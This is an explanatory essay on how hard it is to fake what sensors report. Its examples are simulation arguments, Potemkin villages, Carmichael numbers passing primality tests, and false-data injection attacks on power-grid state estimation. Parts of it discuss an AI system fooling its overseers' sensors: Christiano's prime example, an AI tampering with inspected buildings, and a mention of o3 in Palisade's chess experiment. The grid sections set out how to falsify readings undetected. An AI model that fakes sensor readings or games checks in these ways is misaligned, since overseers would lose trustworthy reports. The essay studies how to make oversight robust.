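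Bostrom used a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second for the processing in a human brain. He multiplied this by 100 billion people, 50 years each and 30 million seconds a year, and gave the total for all of human mental history as roughly 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. The product is about 1.5 × 10³⁴ to 1.5 × 10³⁷, but his argument allows for errors of several orders of magnitude. He cites an estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations per second. At that rate, even the corrected upper total would take about 15 millionths of a second.

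These totals include the computation needed to simulate brains, but not the world around them. Bostrom reasoned that human senses take in at most about 10⁸ bits per second, so supplying their input would take very little computation compared with simulating the brain. But the number of bits in an input is a poor guide to the computation needed to produce it. Whether it will rain tomorrow is a single bit, and forecasters use supercomputers to predict it. The scientists with the vat already have a living brain, so they need to simulate only its surroundings, which Bostrom's totals leave out. That may take little computation if any plausible answer will do, and a lot if the observer can tell whether the answer is right.

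Bostrom recognised an exception of this kind for machines designed to turn unseen microscopic events into results that people can check independently. His main example is the computer. If a simulated person asks a computer for the factors of a 100-digit number, she can check the answer by multiplying, so the simulator has to do the calculation unless it knows a quicker method. Faking the answer then takes about as much computing as finding it. Bostrom thought a mature civilisation could easily manage this, since simulating all our computers would use a negligible share of its computing power. A footnote adds that simulating our machines might eventually take more computing power than simulating our nervous systems.

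A complete microscopic simulation takes far more computation. A quarter-litre glass of water contains about 8 × 10²⁴ molecules. Programs that model molecular motion typically advance in steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second. Even at one operation per molecule per step, which is far too few, simulating the glass for one second would take 8 × 10³⁹ operations. That is hundreds of times the corrected upper figure for the mental history of humanity.

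This calculation also assumes the molecules follow classical physics. In quantum physics, an exact description of n two-state particles can take 2ⁿ numbers, which for 300 particles is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A quantum computer would not have to store all those numbers, but it would still have to represent the particles.

Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, replies that critics who assume a simulation must be fully comprehensive miss the point. He compares a partial simulation to computer games that create the landscape as the player moves through it. The reply is sound as far as the inhabitants are concerned, since a simulation can supply every observation they make without being able to supply every observation they might have made.

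### Answering on demand

A simulator that fills in details only when someone looks has to know when someone is about to look. Bostrom's simulators can track what every simulated person believes and have direct access to their senses and thoughts, so they may be able to anticipate where a person will look. An ordinary faker has to detect probes without access to the observer's mind and produce an answer before the observer expects one. The difficulty depends on how long the observer will wait. A forger can spend a week on a letter from abroad, but simulated sand has to resist a finger as it moves.

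Each answer must also agree with the earlier ones. Dennett describes a party game in which one guest leaves the room, believing that the others will hear about somebody's dream, which she will then have to reconstruct by asking yes-or-no questions. There is no dream. The others answer yes if the last letter of the question is in the first half of the alphabet and no otherwise, except that they must never contradict an earlier answer. The game sometimes collapses quickly into absurdity, but more often it produces a bizarre story that nobody composed.

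Avoiding contradictions becomes harder as the answers accumulate. Twenty answers make 190 pairs, and answers that are consistent in pairs can still contradict each other as a group. For example, any two of the statements "Ann is taller than Beth", "Beth is taller than Carol" and "Carol is taller than Ann" can be true together, but all three cannot. Twenty answers have more than a million combinations to check. The faker can more easily settle on one story that fits every answer so far and answer from that. The faker then has a model of the imaginary world, although it covers only what people have asked about.

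*The Matrix as Metaphysics* (Chalmers, 2003) describes a "just-in-time" simulation, whose makers simulate the room someone is in and extend the simulation when the person walks into another room or flies to another city. They would presumably keep a database of every fact settled so far. This takes much less work to start than simulating the whole world, but it takes more work and creativity as it goes on. If the makers represent only large objects, they also need special arrangements for measurements of very small ones.

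Records and other people can make the model grow quickly. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suggests that a simulation might contain a single city. Its residents would vanish on leaving and return with false memories of having been elsewhere. In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers (2024) objects that the simulator would still have to get those memories from somewhere. Detailed memories of a trip to San Francisco require a detailed model of San Francisco.

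Chalmers also imagines remembering a long video call between himself in New York and Schwitzgebel in California. He thinks a crude imitation of Schwitzgebel would be fairly easy to detect, so the simulator would need something close to a full simulation of him, and of most other people with whom New Yorkers have had rich conversations. Those people would talk about their own friends, who might also appear on video, so a simulator of one city would soon have to simulate billions of people.

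A simulation with fewer contacts or a shorter life avoids much of this cost. Chalmers accepts that someone could simulate one person thinking in a room for a few minutes. If we are in a simulation, he would put the chance that it is a small one at at least one in ten.

A simulator can also save work by controlling the observers. Bostrom's simulator could edit the brain of anyone who noticed a mistake, or go back a few seconds and run the scene again. Chalmers mentions making a person live out a fixed script, which would require no simulation. A faker who can't control the observers cannot easily undo a mistake once two people have written it down.

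### Checks the faker cannot foresee

Much of the saving in Dennett's examples comes from knowing where the victim will look. Film designers insist on knowing the camera's path in advance so that they have to build only what will be in the shot. Dennett explains the show villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly prepared for Catherine the Great the same way, since her itinerary had to be "ironclad". In the finger example, scientists who know all 20 movements in advance have to prepare only 20 responses.

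Suppose Catherine has time to visit 5 of 100 villages, and making one look prosperous costs Potemkin one unit of money. If he knows her route, the deception costs 5 units. If she picks the villages at random on the day and he has no time to react, he must prepare 88 of them to have at least an even chance of fooling her. If he prepares only 5, his chance is about one in 75 million. By keeping her choices secret, Catherine raises the cost of a deception with a reasonable chance of success from 5 units to 88 without making more visits. Visiting the same five villages every year would add little to his cost, because he could reuse what he had built.

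Surprise checks make the faker prepare more places, but they don't make any one place harder to fake. If faking a village's prosperity costs 1 and making it prosperous costs 3, Potemkin can fake all 100 villages for 100 instead of spending 300 to make them prosperous. He can also avoid most of the extra cost of preparing more villages if he can move one set of false fronts to the next village before Catherine arrives. A surprise check is therefore most useful when faking takes longer than the warning the faker gets.

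The inspector's choices must also be unpredictable. Dennett notes that card magicians can make a person feel free to choose any card while steering them to a particular one. An inspector who picks whichever village has the best road may be going where Potemkin wants. Bostrom's simulators would anticipate the inspector's choices by reading the inspector's mind, so trying to be unpredictable would help little against them.

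### Getting the answer into the instrument

Dennett's scientists and Bostrom's simulators already control every route to the observer. The scientists control the ends of the brain's nerves, which act as a common channel for all the senses, and the simulators can write anything into an instrument or a data file. Nearly all their work is deciding what to send.

At the cistern, calculating the scale's reading was easy, but producing it took four tonnes of scrap iron. Suppose working out a consistent set of readings costs 5 and falsifying each of fifteen instruments costs 7, as in the earlier example. The fake then costs 110. A better computer could save at most 5, while buying access to a shared recorder for 20 would save a net 85.

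Bostrom's estimates therefore give no reason to think that fooling instruments behind separate locks would take little effort. Dennett's combinatorial explosion does not protect a reading that anyone can calculate. With a counterfeit coin, nobody has to calculate the readings or deliver them to the sensors, because the metal produces them and the inspector's own hands detect them. Christiano's tiny machines, which could respond to almost any experiment in the vault, would have to work out each result and then physically produce it.

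### Whether a perfect simulation is a fake

The identity claim distinguishes the real outcome from a complete simulation of it. Chalmers argues that the difference may not be important for people who have always lived in such a simulation, since most of their ordinary beliefs would be true.

Chalmers arrives at this by considering three claims about the universe that could turn out to be true. Physical processes might consist of computations at a level below particles. Beings outside our space and time might have created the universe. Our minds might lie outside physical space and interact with it. None of these discoveries would mean that tables do not exist, just as quantum mechanics did not. Chalmers argues that living in a lifelong simulation amounts to all three claims being true, if the creators designed the computations to simulate a world. The inhabitants should therefore conclude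 that tables exist and consist of bits.

The argument depends on the simulation being detailed and lasting. Someone in a just-in-time simulation has many true beliefs about the room they are in but many false ones about distant places. The argument also depends on disputed views about what makes something physical. In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, Chalmers answers Terry Horgan, who holds that our experience acquaints us with real space and that nothing in a computer has the spatial properties we perceive. Chalmers replies that real space already differs from the space we seem to perceive, since physics makes it relative to a frame of reference, yet people are still six feet tall.

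A simulation could match every observation and still lack what made the original valuable. Grace Helton raises the possibility that the other people in a simulation have no minds, so that a person's friends behave exactly like friends but feel nothing. Chalmers agrees that this would be very bad, more because the minds would be missing than because the person would lack knowledge of them. He suggests only that life in a simulation is roughly as good as life in an unsimulated world with the same structure and corresponding minds.

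It is less clear that leaving out the minds would make the simulation easier to run. Chalmers doubts that a person could behave just like a human without any mental states. One possible exception is Ned Block's "Blockhead", an imagined machine that looks up every reply in a vast table, but Chalmers thinks nobody could realistically build it because of the same combinatorial explosion that defeated Dennett's scientists.

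Chalmers reaches a different conclusion about someone who has only recently entered a simulation. Suppose scientists in Tucson connect a person to a simulation in which she flies to Las Vegas and gambles at a casino. Her belief that she is in Las Vegas is false, because the name still refers to the city in the world where she has spent most of her life. The waterworks is in a similar position when it asks for eight cubic metres of drinking water. Its request refers to the water its customers have always drunk, and they could not drink simulated water even if the simulation were accurate to the last molecule.

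## Carmichael numbers and repeated tests

Some fakes, such as composite numbers that pass a test for primes, require no simulation or interference with the sensors. A composite number has divisors other than 1 and itself, but searching for them takes far too long when the number has hundreds of digits, so mathematicians rely on quick tests that can be wrong. Certain composites pass a standard test because of how their factors are related. Someone who wants a prime and accepts any number that passes is in the overseer's position, and a composite that passes is the fake. Mathematicians can prove how often such tests fail and count the composites that pass, but nobody can do this for cameras.

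### The Fermat test

The test uses a theorem of Pierre de Fermat. If n is prime and a is any whole number, then aⁿ and a leave the same remainder on division by n (written aⁿ = a (mod n)). The tester picks a number a, called the base, and works out the remainder of aⁿ. If it differs from the remainder of a, n is composite. With base 2, 7 passes because 2⁷ is 128, which is 2 more than a multiple of 7. But 15 fails because 2¹⁵ is 32,768, which is 8 more than a multiple of 15. Computers can find the remainder quickly, even for very large n, by repeated squaring.

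A composite may pass with one base and fail with another. The number 341, which is 11 × 31, passes with base 2 but fails with base 3, where the remainder is 168. Repeating the test with new bases therefore often helps. Conrad's *Fermat's Test* uses a slightly stricter version, which requires aⁿ⁻¹ to leave a remainder of 1. The composite 91 passes this version with 36 of the 90 possible bases, so it would pass with ten random bases about once in 9,500 attempts.

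Multiplying probabilities in this way doesn't work for every composite, because the errors are not independent. Of the 332 odd composites below 1,000, six (less than 2%) pass the original test with base 3, and three (341, 561 and 645) pass with base 2. If the two results were unrelated, the chance that any of those three also passed with base 3 would be only about 5%. But 561 does pass with base 3, and with every other base.

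### Why 561 always passes

The factors of 561 are 3, 11 and 17. Fermat's theorem has a second form, which is that if a prime p does not divide a, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by p. Applying it to each factor gives:

- For 3, a² leaves a remainder of 1. Since 560 = 2 × 280, a⁵⁶⁰ does too, and multiplying by a once more shows that a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a.
- For 11, a¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 1, and 560 = 10 × 56, so the same holds.
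- For 17, a¹⁶ leaves a remainder of 1, and 560 = 16 × 35, so it holds again.

If a is a multiple of one of these primes, so is a⁵⁶¹, and the two remainders still match because both are 0. The difference a⁵⁶¹ − a is therefore divisible by 3, 11 and 17 for every integer a. Since these are different primes, it is also divisible by their product, 561.

Composites that pass with every base are called Carmichael numbers, after Robert Carmichael, and 561 is the smallest. A composite n is a Carmichael number exactly when it has no repeated prime factor and p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime factor p.

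The number 561 is a counterfeit, like the river water in the cistern. Someone who tests it with 500 bases learns no more than someone who tests it with one, even if they choose the bases independently. Every pass has the same cause, which is that 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560, so the increment claim fails for each added base.

Conrad's stricter version of the Fermat test shows that 561 is composite when the tester picks any of the 240 bases that share a factor with it. The test would rarely detect a Carmichael number whose prime factors all have dozens of digits, because a tester would almost never pick a base that shares a factor with the number.

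### A test that no composite reliably passes

The Miller–Rabin test uses the same powers but also checks the steps before the last one. It relies on the fact that if n is prime and x² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n, then x must leave a remainder of 1 or n − 1. This is because n divides x² − 1, which equals (x − 1)(x + 1), and a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors. If n is composite, some of its prime factors can divide x − 1 and the rest x + 1, which allows other values of x.

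To test 561 with base 2, the tester halves 560 until it is odd, which gives 35, then calculates 2³⁵ and squares it repeatedly.

| Power of 2 | Remainder on division by 561 |
|---|---|
| 2³⁵ | 263 |
| 2⁷⁰ | 166 |
| 2¹⁴⁰ | 67 |
| 2²⁸⁰ | 1 |
| 2⁵⁶⁰ | 1 |

The Fermat test checks only the last row, which is consistent with 561 being prime. But 67² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, and 67 is neither 1 nor 560, so 561 must be composite. The calculation also shows that 561 = 33 × 17, since 67² − 1 = 66 × 68, and 561 shares the factor 33 with 66 and the factor 17 with 68.

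Rabin (1980), in *Probabilistic Algorithm for Testing Primality*, proved that for any composite number above 4, at least three quarters of the possible bases show that it is composite. If k bases are drawn independently at random, a given composite passes all k tests with probability at most 4⁻ᵏ. For ten bases, that is at most one in 1,048,576.

Most composites pass with far fewer bases than this limit allows. For example, 561 passes with only 10 of its 560 bases. Some Carmichael numbers come close to the limit, such as Rabin's example of 652,969,351, which fails with 75.13% of bases. The theorem covers these worst cases because it applies to each number separately, not to an average. The Fermat test also works very well on average, but it has no such limit for the exceptions.

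Even the Miller–Rabin test does not make errors independent in every sense. Beauchemin, Brassard and colleagues (1988), in *The Generation of Random Numbers That Are Probably Prime*, point out that if a tester picks a number at random and it passes one round, it becomes much more likely to pass the next. The first pass suggests that it may be one of the composites that many bases fail to expose. The theorem still guarantees that a composite has less than a one-in-four chance of passing the next round, however the earlier rounds went.

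The ceiling also requires the bases to be random. Beauchemin and colleagues note that one composite below 25 billion passes with all four of the bases 2, 3, 5 and 7, so a tester who always used those four would accept it every time. Davenport's *Primality Testing Revisited* discusses a 29-digit composite in connection with computer algebra's use of a fixed list of bases. Publishing the list lets a deceiver prepare for it in advance, as Catherine's published itinerary did.

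### What a random search finds first

Carmichael numbers defeat the Fermat test completely, but a random search will hardly ever find one. In 2026, Shallue and Webster counted 308,279,939 of them below 10²⁴ (*Algorithms for Carmichael Numbers*). Platt found that the same range contains 18,435,599,767,349,200,867,866 primes (*Computing π(x) Analytically*, 2012), about 60 trillion for each Carmichael number.

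Someone drawing numbers at random up to 10²⁴ would need about 54 draws on average to find a prime, and about 3.2 quadrillion to find a Carmichael number. Carmichael numbers also become rarer faster than primes as numbers grow. When Shallue and Webster raised the upper limit of the count from 10²² to 10²⁴, the range became 100 times as large but contained only about six times as many Carmichael numbers.

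Anyone looking for a fake can find one much more easily than by drawing numbers at random. Shallue and Webster describe a method due to Chernick, in which the product of 6m + 1, 12m + 1 and 18m + 1 is a Carmichael number if all three are prime. For example, m = 1 gives 7 × 13 × 19 = 1,729. For products near 10²⁴, the usual estimates of how often such numbers are prime suggest that all three will be prime for one value of m in a few hundred.

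The number of random draws therefore greatly overstates the work needed to fake a prime. But even with the recipe, making one false prime requires finding three primes that fit together, so when any prime will do, finding a real one of the same size takes less work.

### When the real thing becomes harder to find

Christiano's essay for ARC describes how the ranking can reverse. Suppose people notice that the Fermat test often passes, form the idea of a prime number to explain it, and ask an AI to find a large prime that also has some property P. If the AI uses the Fermat test as its definition of a prime, and P is rare among primes but common among composites, the AI may return a Carmichael number.

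Suppose P holds for one Carmichael number in ten but only one prime in 10¹⁶. Then about 31 million Carmichael numbers and 1.8 million primes below 10²⁴ satisfy P.

| Random search below 10²⁴ | Average draws to find a prime | Average draws to find a Carmichael number |
|---|---|---|
| For any number | 54 | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| For a number with property P | 5.4 × 10¹⁷ | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ |

If someone used enough bases to eliminate the ordinary composites and accepted the first number with property P that passed, that number would be composite about 94% of the time. Requiring property P made a passing composite ten times harder to find, but it made a prime 10¹⁶ times harder to find. So fooling the sensors can be easier than doing the task even when fooling them has become harder. A set of sensors that is good enough for an easy task may not be good enough for a hard one.

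If P is the property of being an even number greater than 2, no prime has P, so any number with P that passes the primality tests must be composite. o3 was in a similar position in Palisade's chess experiment.

Adding Fermat bases doesn't reverse the ranking again, but adding Miller–Rabin rounds does. Beauchemin and colleagues give the formula for a number drawn at random from some set:

chance that a number that passes is composite = e / (e + p/(1 − p))

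Here p is the share of primes in the set and e is the chance that a composite from the set passes. Rabin's theorem guarantees only that e is below 4⁻ᵏ. If p is much smaller than 4⁻ᵏ, a number that passes may still be almost certainly composite. So even if a composite has only a one-in-a-million chance of passing, the chance that an accepted number is composite can be much higher.

As an extreme case, suppose every composite below 10²⁴ has property P, along with the same 1.8 million primes. There are then about 5.4 × 10¹⁷ composites for each prime. By the theorem's upper bound alone, ten rounds could let through 500 billion composites for each prime. Thirty rounds would let through fewer than one for every two primes, and forty fewer than one for every two million. Each round cuts the number of possible fakes at least fourfold, so a modest number of extra rounds can make up for an enormous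 increase in the difficulty of the task, which is what the argument for optimism requires of a sensor.

Christiano notes that people knew the Fermat test for many years before they had a test that was both robust and quick, in the 1970s. He knows of no automatic way to turn the Fermat test into one of the stronger tests. Hardening sensors presents the same difficulty, since an overseer who doesn't know how a fake works may keep adding checks that the fake passes for the same reason.

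### Where the analogy stops

Christiano has doubts about the analogy. Whether a number is prime may be more like a bare fact, without the rich internal structure of, say, a human face. It would be very strange if an AI understood faces too poorly to tell real ones from tampered footage. Good tests for primes also exist, and he knows of no clear case where two distinct mechanisms produce the same result and no efficient method can tell them apart.

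The factors of 561 also stay the same whichever base the tester chooses. Even someone who picks a composite to deceive the tester has to do so before seeing the random bases, so Rabin's theorem still applies. But an AI system in charge of a building may be able to change what is there after the inspectors choose their instruments, or interfere with the choice.

The theorem also doesn't cover tampering with the computer that runs the test. Rabin calculated that thirty rounds bring the chance of error below one in a billion billion, which he called small compared with the frequency of machine errors. But all thirty rounds depend on the same computer, so tampering with it could affect every round.

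## Power grid meters and the number of readings to falsify

Engineers can do a similar count for the physical sensors in an electric power grid. A control centre collects readings from hundreds or thousands of meters, and a computer checks whether they are consistent with each other. Engineers know the equations that relate the readings, so they can calculate how many someone would have to falsify together for a false picture of the grid to pass the check. That number roughly measures how much effort the faking takes.

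### How a control centre checks its meters

A grid consists of lines and buses, which are the points where lines, generators and customers connect. Operators want to know the grid's state, a list of quantities from which they can calculate everything else. In the simplified model that much of this research uses, the state is one voltage angle per bus, which is how far the bus's alternating voltage runs ahead of or behind that of a reference bus. Power flows along a line from the bus with the larger angle to the bus with the smaller one, in proportion to the difference.

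The computer infers the angles from readings of power, a process called state estimation. It uses the equation

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings, x is the state, and e is the meters' errors. H is a table of how much each part of the state affects each reading, determined by the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines. There are more readings than state variables, and every meter is slightly wrong, so usually no state fits the readings perfectly. The computer picks the state x̂ that fits best, giving more weight to the more accurate meters. It raises an alarm if the total misfit between the actual readings and those x̂ would produce, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold. Operators set the threshold so that ordinary errors rarely trigger the alarm, for example 5% of the time.

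This works well against accidents, because a broken meter usually disagrees with the meters around it. *PSSE Redux* (2017), a review of estimation methods, describes a simulated 14-bus grid in which three readings were 20% too high. The ordinary best fit had an average error of 0.143. A method that gives less weight to outlying readings cut this to 0.039, close to the 0.037 of an ideal method supplied with the list of readings to ignore.

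Power engineers had also developed methods for handling several bad readings that mask one another, but these methods can miss deliberate falsification. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) pointed out in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that all these methods relied on the same misfit to detect errors, and proved that some falsifications leave the misfit unchanged.

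Suppose c is any change in the state, such as a larger angle at one bus. If the grid really changed by c, the readings would change by Hc. If someone adds Hc to the readings while the grid stays the same, the best-fitting state moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new misfit is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The two Hc terms cancel, so if the honest readings did not trigger the alarm, the false ones will not either.

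This is close to the identity claim. To leave the misfit unchanged, a falsifier has to make every meter show what it would have shown if the grid had really been in a different state. But most readings may be the same in both states, and the falsifier can leave those alone, so the work depends on how many meters would read differently.

### A grid with three meters

Suppose a substation sends power out along two lines, A and B. One meter measures the flow on A, another the flow on B, and a third the total. Line A carries 30 megawatts (MW) and line B carries 20, so the third meter reads 50.

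If only A's reading is false, and shows 40 MW, the three readings no longer add up. The best fit puts A at 36.7, B at 16.7 and the sum at 53.3. Each reading is 3.3 MW from the fit, which triggers the alarm if the meters are normally much more accurate than that.

If the sum also reads 60, all three readings fit a grid in which A carries 40 and B carries 20. In the notation above, c is (10, 0) and Hc is (10, 0, 10). Falsifying A undetected therefore takes two consistent false readings out of three. Another way is to report 10 for B and leave the sum at its true value of 50, but that also takes two false readings.

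A fourth meter that reads A minus B raises the number of readings to falsify to three out of four. It shows 10 in the real grid and would show 20 if A carried 40 and B carried 20. Falsifying B as well doesn't reduce the number, because a B reading of 10 keeps the sum the same but changes the difference, and a B reading of 30 does the reverse.

Now suppose the fourth meter is a second one on line B. The number of readings to falsify stays at two, because B carries 20 in both the real grid and the false picture. It would still be two with a hundred meters on B, even if they came from different makers and sat behind separate locks, which would make them independent in both senses. The increment claim fails for each of these meters because none of them measures anything the fake changes.

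### Ten readings out of 1,122

Liu and colleagues counted the readings an attacker would have to falsify in simulations of standard test grids. The largest grid had 300 buses and 1,122 meters. Giving one state variable a consistent false value usually took about 10 false readings, less than 1% of the total. It took at most 27 if the rest of the state could change with that variable, and at most 40 if everything else had to stay the same. Giving ten variables false values at once took between 55 and 140.

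In all five test grids, which ranged from 9 to 300 buses, an attack on the weakest point required falsifying only four meter readings. The 118-bus grid has 490 meters and the 300-bus grid has more than twice as many, but the extra meters did not raise this minimum.

Few readings need to be falsified because H is mostly zeros. A bus's angle affects only the flows on its own lines and the power balance at the buses those lines reach. The 300-bus grid has 411 lines with a reading at each end, plus one reading of the power entering or leaving at each bus, for a total of 1,122 readings. With meters placed this way, a bus with one line affects four readings and a bus with three lines affects ten. The average bus has between two and three lines. Extending the grid elsewhere adds meters, but few of them are connected to any given bus.

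Every sensor in the cistern would read differently if half the water were missing, whereas more than a thousand meters in the grid may not depend on the quantity in question. Whoever falsifies a value has to keep it consistent with neighbouring readings, but can report the rest of the grid truthfully.

An intruder who controls a random set of meters is much less dangerous. Random control of 30% of the meters allowed some consistent falsification about 60% of the time on the 300-bus grid, but only about 10% of the time on the 118-bus grid. Falsifying one particular variable generally required a larger share of the meters, and the chance of success passed 60% only when the share passed 70%. Knowing the grid accounts for the large gap between these figures and ten meters.

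In a longer version of the paper with the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) stressed that the result depends on strong assumptions. The falsifier must know the grid's current configuration, which changes often because of maintenance and equipment failures. Normally only control centres have this information, and power companies restrict access to them. The falsifier must also be able to change readings before the computer uses them, although many of the meters are in protected places such as substations. Experienced operators may notice a problem even when the alarm does not go off.

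The number of readings is therefore only part of the effort an attack takes. Learning H could take far more work than falsifying ten readings, and an attacker with access to a shared data link could falsify all ten with little more work than one. The simulations counted meters and did not estimate how hard any of them would be to reach.

They also used the simplified, linear model, which becomes less accurate for large grids. Real alternating-current grids follow nonlinear equations, so the readings a change would produce depend on the state the grid is already in. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) notes that this helps the operator detect false data, but someone who knows the estimated state can still avoid detection. The falsifier therefore needs more information, but not necessarily more false readings.

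### The security index

Operators can use the same mathematics to find out which meters most need protection. The security index of a meter is the smallest number of readings, including its own, that must be false together for that meter to be wrong without changing the misfit. Sou, Sandberg and Johansson (2012), in *On the Exact Solution to a Smart Grid Cyber-Security Analysis Problem*, write it for meter k as

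security index of k = the minimum of ‖Hc‖₀ over all c for which the k-th entry of Hc is 1

The symbol ‖Hc‖₀ means the number of nonzero entries in Hc, which is the number of false readings. The condition requires meter k's reading to be one of them. The choice of 1 is arbitrary, because multiplying c by a thousand makes the false values a thousand times larger without changing how many there are. In the three-meter grid, every meter has an index of 2. Adding the meter for A minus B raises every index to 3.

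Sou and colleagues calculated the index for test grids of up to 2,736 buses and found many meters with an index of only 1 or 2. They assumed one flow meter on every line and no meters for the power entering or leaving at each bus, so these grids had less redundancy than those in the 2009 simulations. When a line is the only connection to part of such a grid, the other meters can't be used to check the reading on that line, so its meter has an index of 1.

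They also proved that the index is the answer to an older question about reliability. It is the size of the smallest group of meters, including meter k, for which the state can't be determined if the whole group is lost but can be if only meter k is kept. An engineer who adds spare meters so that the grid can survive breakdowns therefore also raises the number of readings an attacker must falsify, provided the spares measure something relevant.

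### What protected meters add

If a meter can't be falsified, an attacker can't fake any state that would change its reading. But protecting a meter doesn't always increase the number of readings the attacker must falsify. In the three-meter grid, faking the value of A still takes two false readings when the sum meter is protected, because the attacker can change the readings for A and B by equal and opposite amounts.

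But protecting one meter can make others useful. In the version with one meter on A, a hundred on B, and one on the sum, a false value for A needs only two false readings without protection, and the hundred meters on B add nothing. If the sum is protected at 50, A can appear to carry 40 only if B appears to carry 10. All hundred meters on B show 20, so they must be falsified along with the meter on A, which raises the count from 2 to 101.

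Undetected falsification becomes impossible once the protected meters alone determine the whole state, because a false reading from any other meter will be inconsistent with theirs. *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid* (2016) calls such a group a "basic measurement set". It needs only as many meters as there are state variables, which is about 300 of the 1,122 meters on the 300-bus grid. But a power company may not be able to afford to protect several hundred meters. The work also takes a long time, and many variables may stay exposed in the meantime if the company protects meters in a random order.

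*Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) proves that a falsifier cannot change a variable undetected if the protected meters determine that variable by themselves. A company can therefore protect its most important variables first by securing fewer meters than the whole grid would require, though the rest of the grid may remain vulnerable.

Adding sensors doesn't always raise the minimum, even when every new sensor is secure. *Minimum Sparsity of Unobservable Power Network Attacks* (Zhao, Goldsmith and Poor, 2016) studies attacks that change the power generated or used at several buses without any secure sensor detecting it. Unlike in an attack that falsifies readings, the readings here are true and the change is real. But the calculation is similar, since it also depends on which states of the grid produce the same sensor readings.

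They added sensors one at a time to seven test grids of 30 to 3,012 buses, placing each one to counter the most damaging of the simplest hidden changes. A grid often had many hidden changes that involved the same small number of buses. Each new sensor eliminated some of them, but the minimum number of buses involved in a hidden change stayed the same as long as others remained. On the 30-bus grid, this minimum never rose above three. The largest potential effect of these hidden changes still fell quickly, so the sensors reduced the possible damage even when they did not raise the minimum.

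Sensors on less than a third of the buses (31.1% on average) made hidden changes impossible in all seven grids. Each sensor measured the voltage at its own bus and the currents on the connected lines, which also revealed the voltages at neighbouring buses. The minimum number of readings an attacker had to falsify to hide a change stayed low through most of the installation, and then no number was enough in the model. An operator who stopped at 20% of the buses might see little improvement in that minimum and wrongly conclude that more sensors would never help.

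### Detecting a fake and correcting it

When an alarm goes off, operators know that some reading is false, but they may not know which one. If the three meters show 40 for A, 20 for B and 50 for the sum, the true value of A may be 30, the true value of B may be 10, or the true sum may be 60. Each explanation requires one false reading, so operators have no reason to prefer any of them based on the readings.

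The fourth meter, which measures A minus B, shows which reading is wrong. If it reads 10, the readings for B, the sum and the difference are all consistent with A being 30. Only the meter on A gives a different value, so the operators can ignore that meter.

*PSSE Redux* gives the general rule in terms of D, the smallest number of readings that differ between any two states of the grid. If the meters have no ordinary errors, operators can always detect up to D − 1 false readings but can correct only up to (D − 1)/2, rounded down.

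| Meters | D | False readings always detected | False readings always corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and the sum | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A, B, the sum and the difference | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| A, a hundred on B, and the sum | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| The same, with the sum protected | 101 | 100 | 50 |

When too many readings are false, trying to correct them can make things worse. In the four-meter grid, suppose the meters for A and the sum falsely read 40 and 60, while those for B and the difference correctly read 20 and 10. The alarm goes off because the readings for A and B give a difference of 20, not 10. But A, B and the sum agree with one another, so an operator who looks for the smallest set of bad readings will discard the correct difference reading and accept that A is 40. An operator who stopped trusting the readings would avoid this mistake.

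Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, extended the rule to systems that change over time. If an attacker can choose the readings of up to q sensors, the system's true state can always be recovered if and only if any two different starting states eventually produce different readings on more than 2q sensors.

The reason is the same as in the three-meter example. If two states differ on only 2q sensors, q of them can report one state and q the other. Either group could be the false one, and both explanations involve q false sensors. With at least one more sensor, the true explanation involves fewer false sensors than the other.

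Therefore, no method can guarantee recovery unless fewer than half of the sensors are false. With 15 sensors, the maximum is 7 false ones. Fawzi and colleagues proved that "almost all" systems reach this maximum, meaning that a system with randomly chosen numbers in its equations would reach it with probability one.

Power grids are not random, however. With 1,122 sensors, the maximum number of correctable false readings would be 560, but if two grid states differ in only four readings, a single set of readings guarantees correction of only one false reading and detection of three. Watching the system over time can help, because a difference that begins in one place may spread to sensors elsewhere. For example, a thermometer may not register a heater in the next room until an hour later. Under the theorem, every sensor the difference reaches counts, but collecting more sets of readings than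 there are state variables adds nothing.

The guarantee also has several conditions:

- The system must follow known linear equations, and the sensors must have no ordinary errors.
- The same sensors must be false throughout the period. Fawzi and colleagues consider this realistic if taking over a sensor takes much longer than estimating the state.
- The number of false sensors must be no greater than q.
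- The computer must find the smallest set of false sensors that explains the readings, which can take impractically long. A faster method exists, but it guarantees recovery only under a stricter condition on how evenly differences show across the sensors.

Designers can sometimes meet the main condition by changing the system. Fawzi and colleagues show that a local controller with trustworthy readings and enough influence over the system can make differences spread until every sensor shows them. The central control room can then recover from any minority of false reports. This change barely reduces the controller's ordinary performance.

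Ordinary measurement errors make recovery less exact. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) considers three sensors, one of which may be falsified. Without errors, the other two would agree exactly and expose the third. With errors, they agree only roughly, so a small falsification can go unnoticed if it is within their usual disagreement. One can still find two sensors that give a reliable estimate, though one of them may be slightly falsified.

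### When the true state cannot be recovered

*Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) covers what operators can do when the sensors do not meet these conditions. It starts from the set of all states that could explain the readings. If there is too little redundancy to narrow this set to the true state, several states remain, and the aim is to find control actions that are safe despite the uncertainty. In the four-meter example, an operator would keep both 30 and 40 as possible values for A and avoid any action that would overload the line at 40.

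To find all the possible states, the defender has to check every group of sensors that might be false. There are 15,504 possible groups if 5 of 20 sensors are false, and about 121 billion if 12 of 50 are false. Adding sensors can make a fake harder to construct, but it can also make it much harder for the defender to work out what happened.

*State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) presents two methods that can recover the exact state even when more than half of the sensors give false readings. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires success against every possible falsification, because the new methods need further conditions. If most sensors consistently reported another possible state, operators with no other information could not tell that the majority was wrong.

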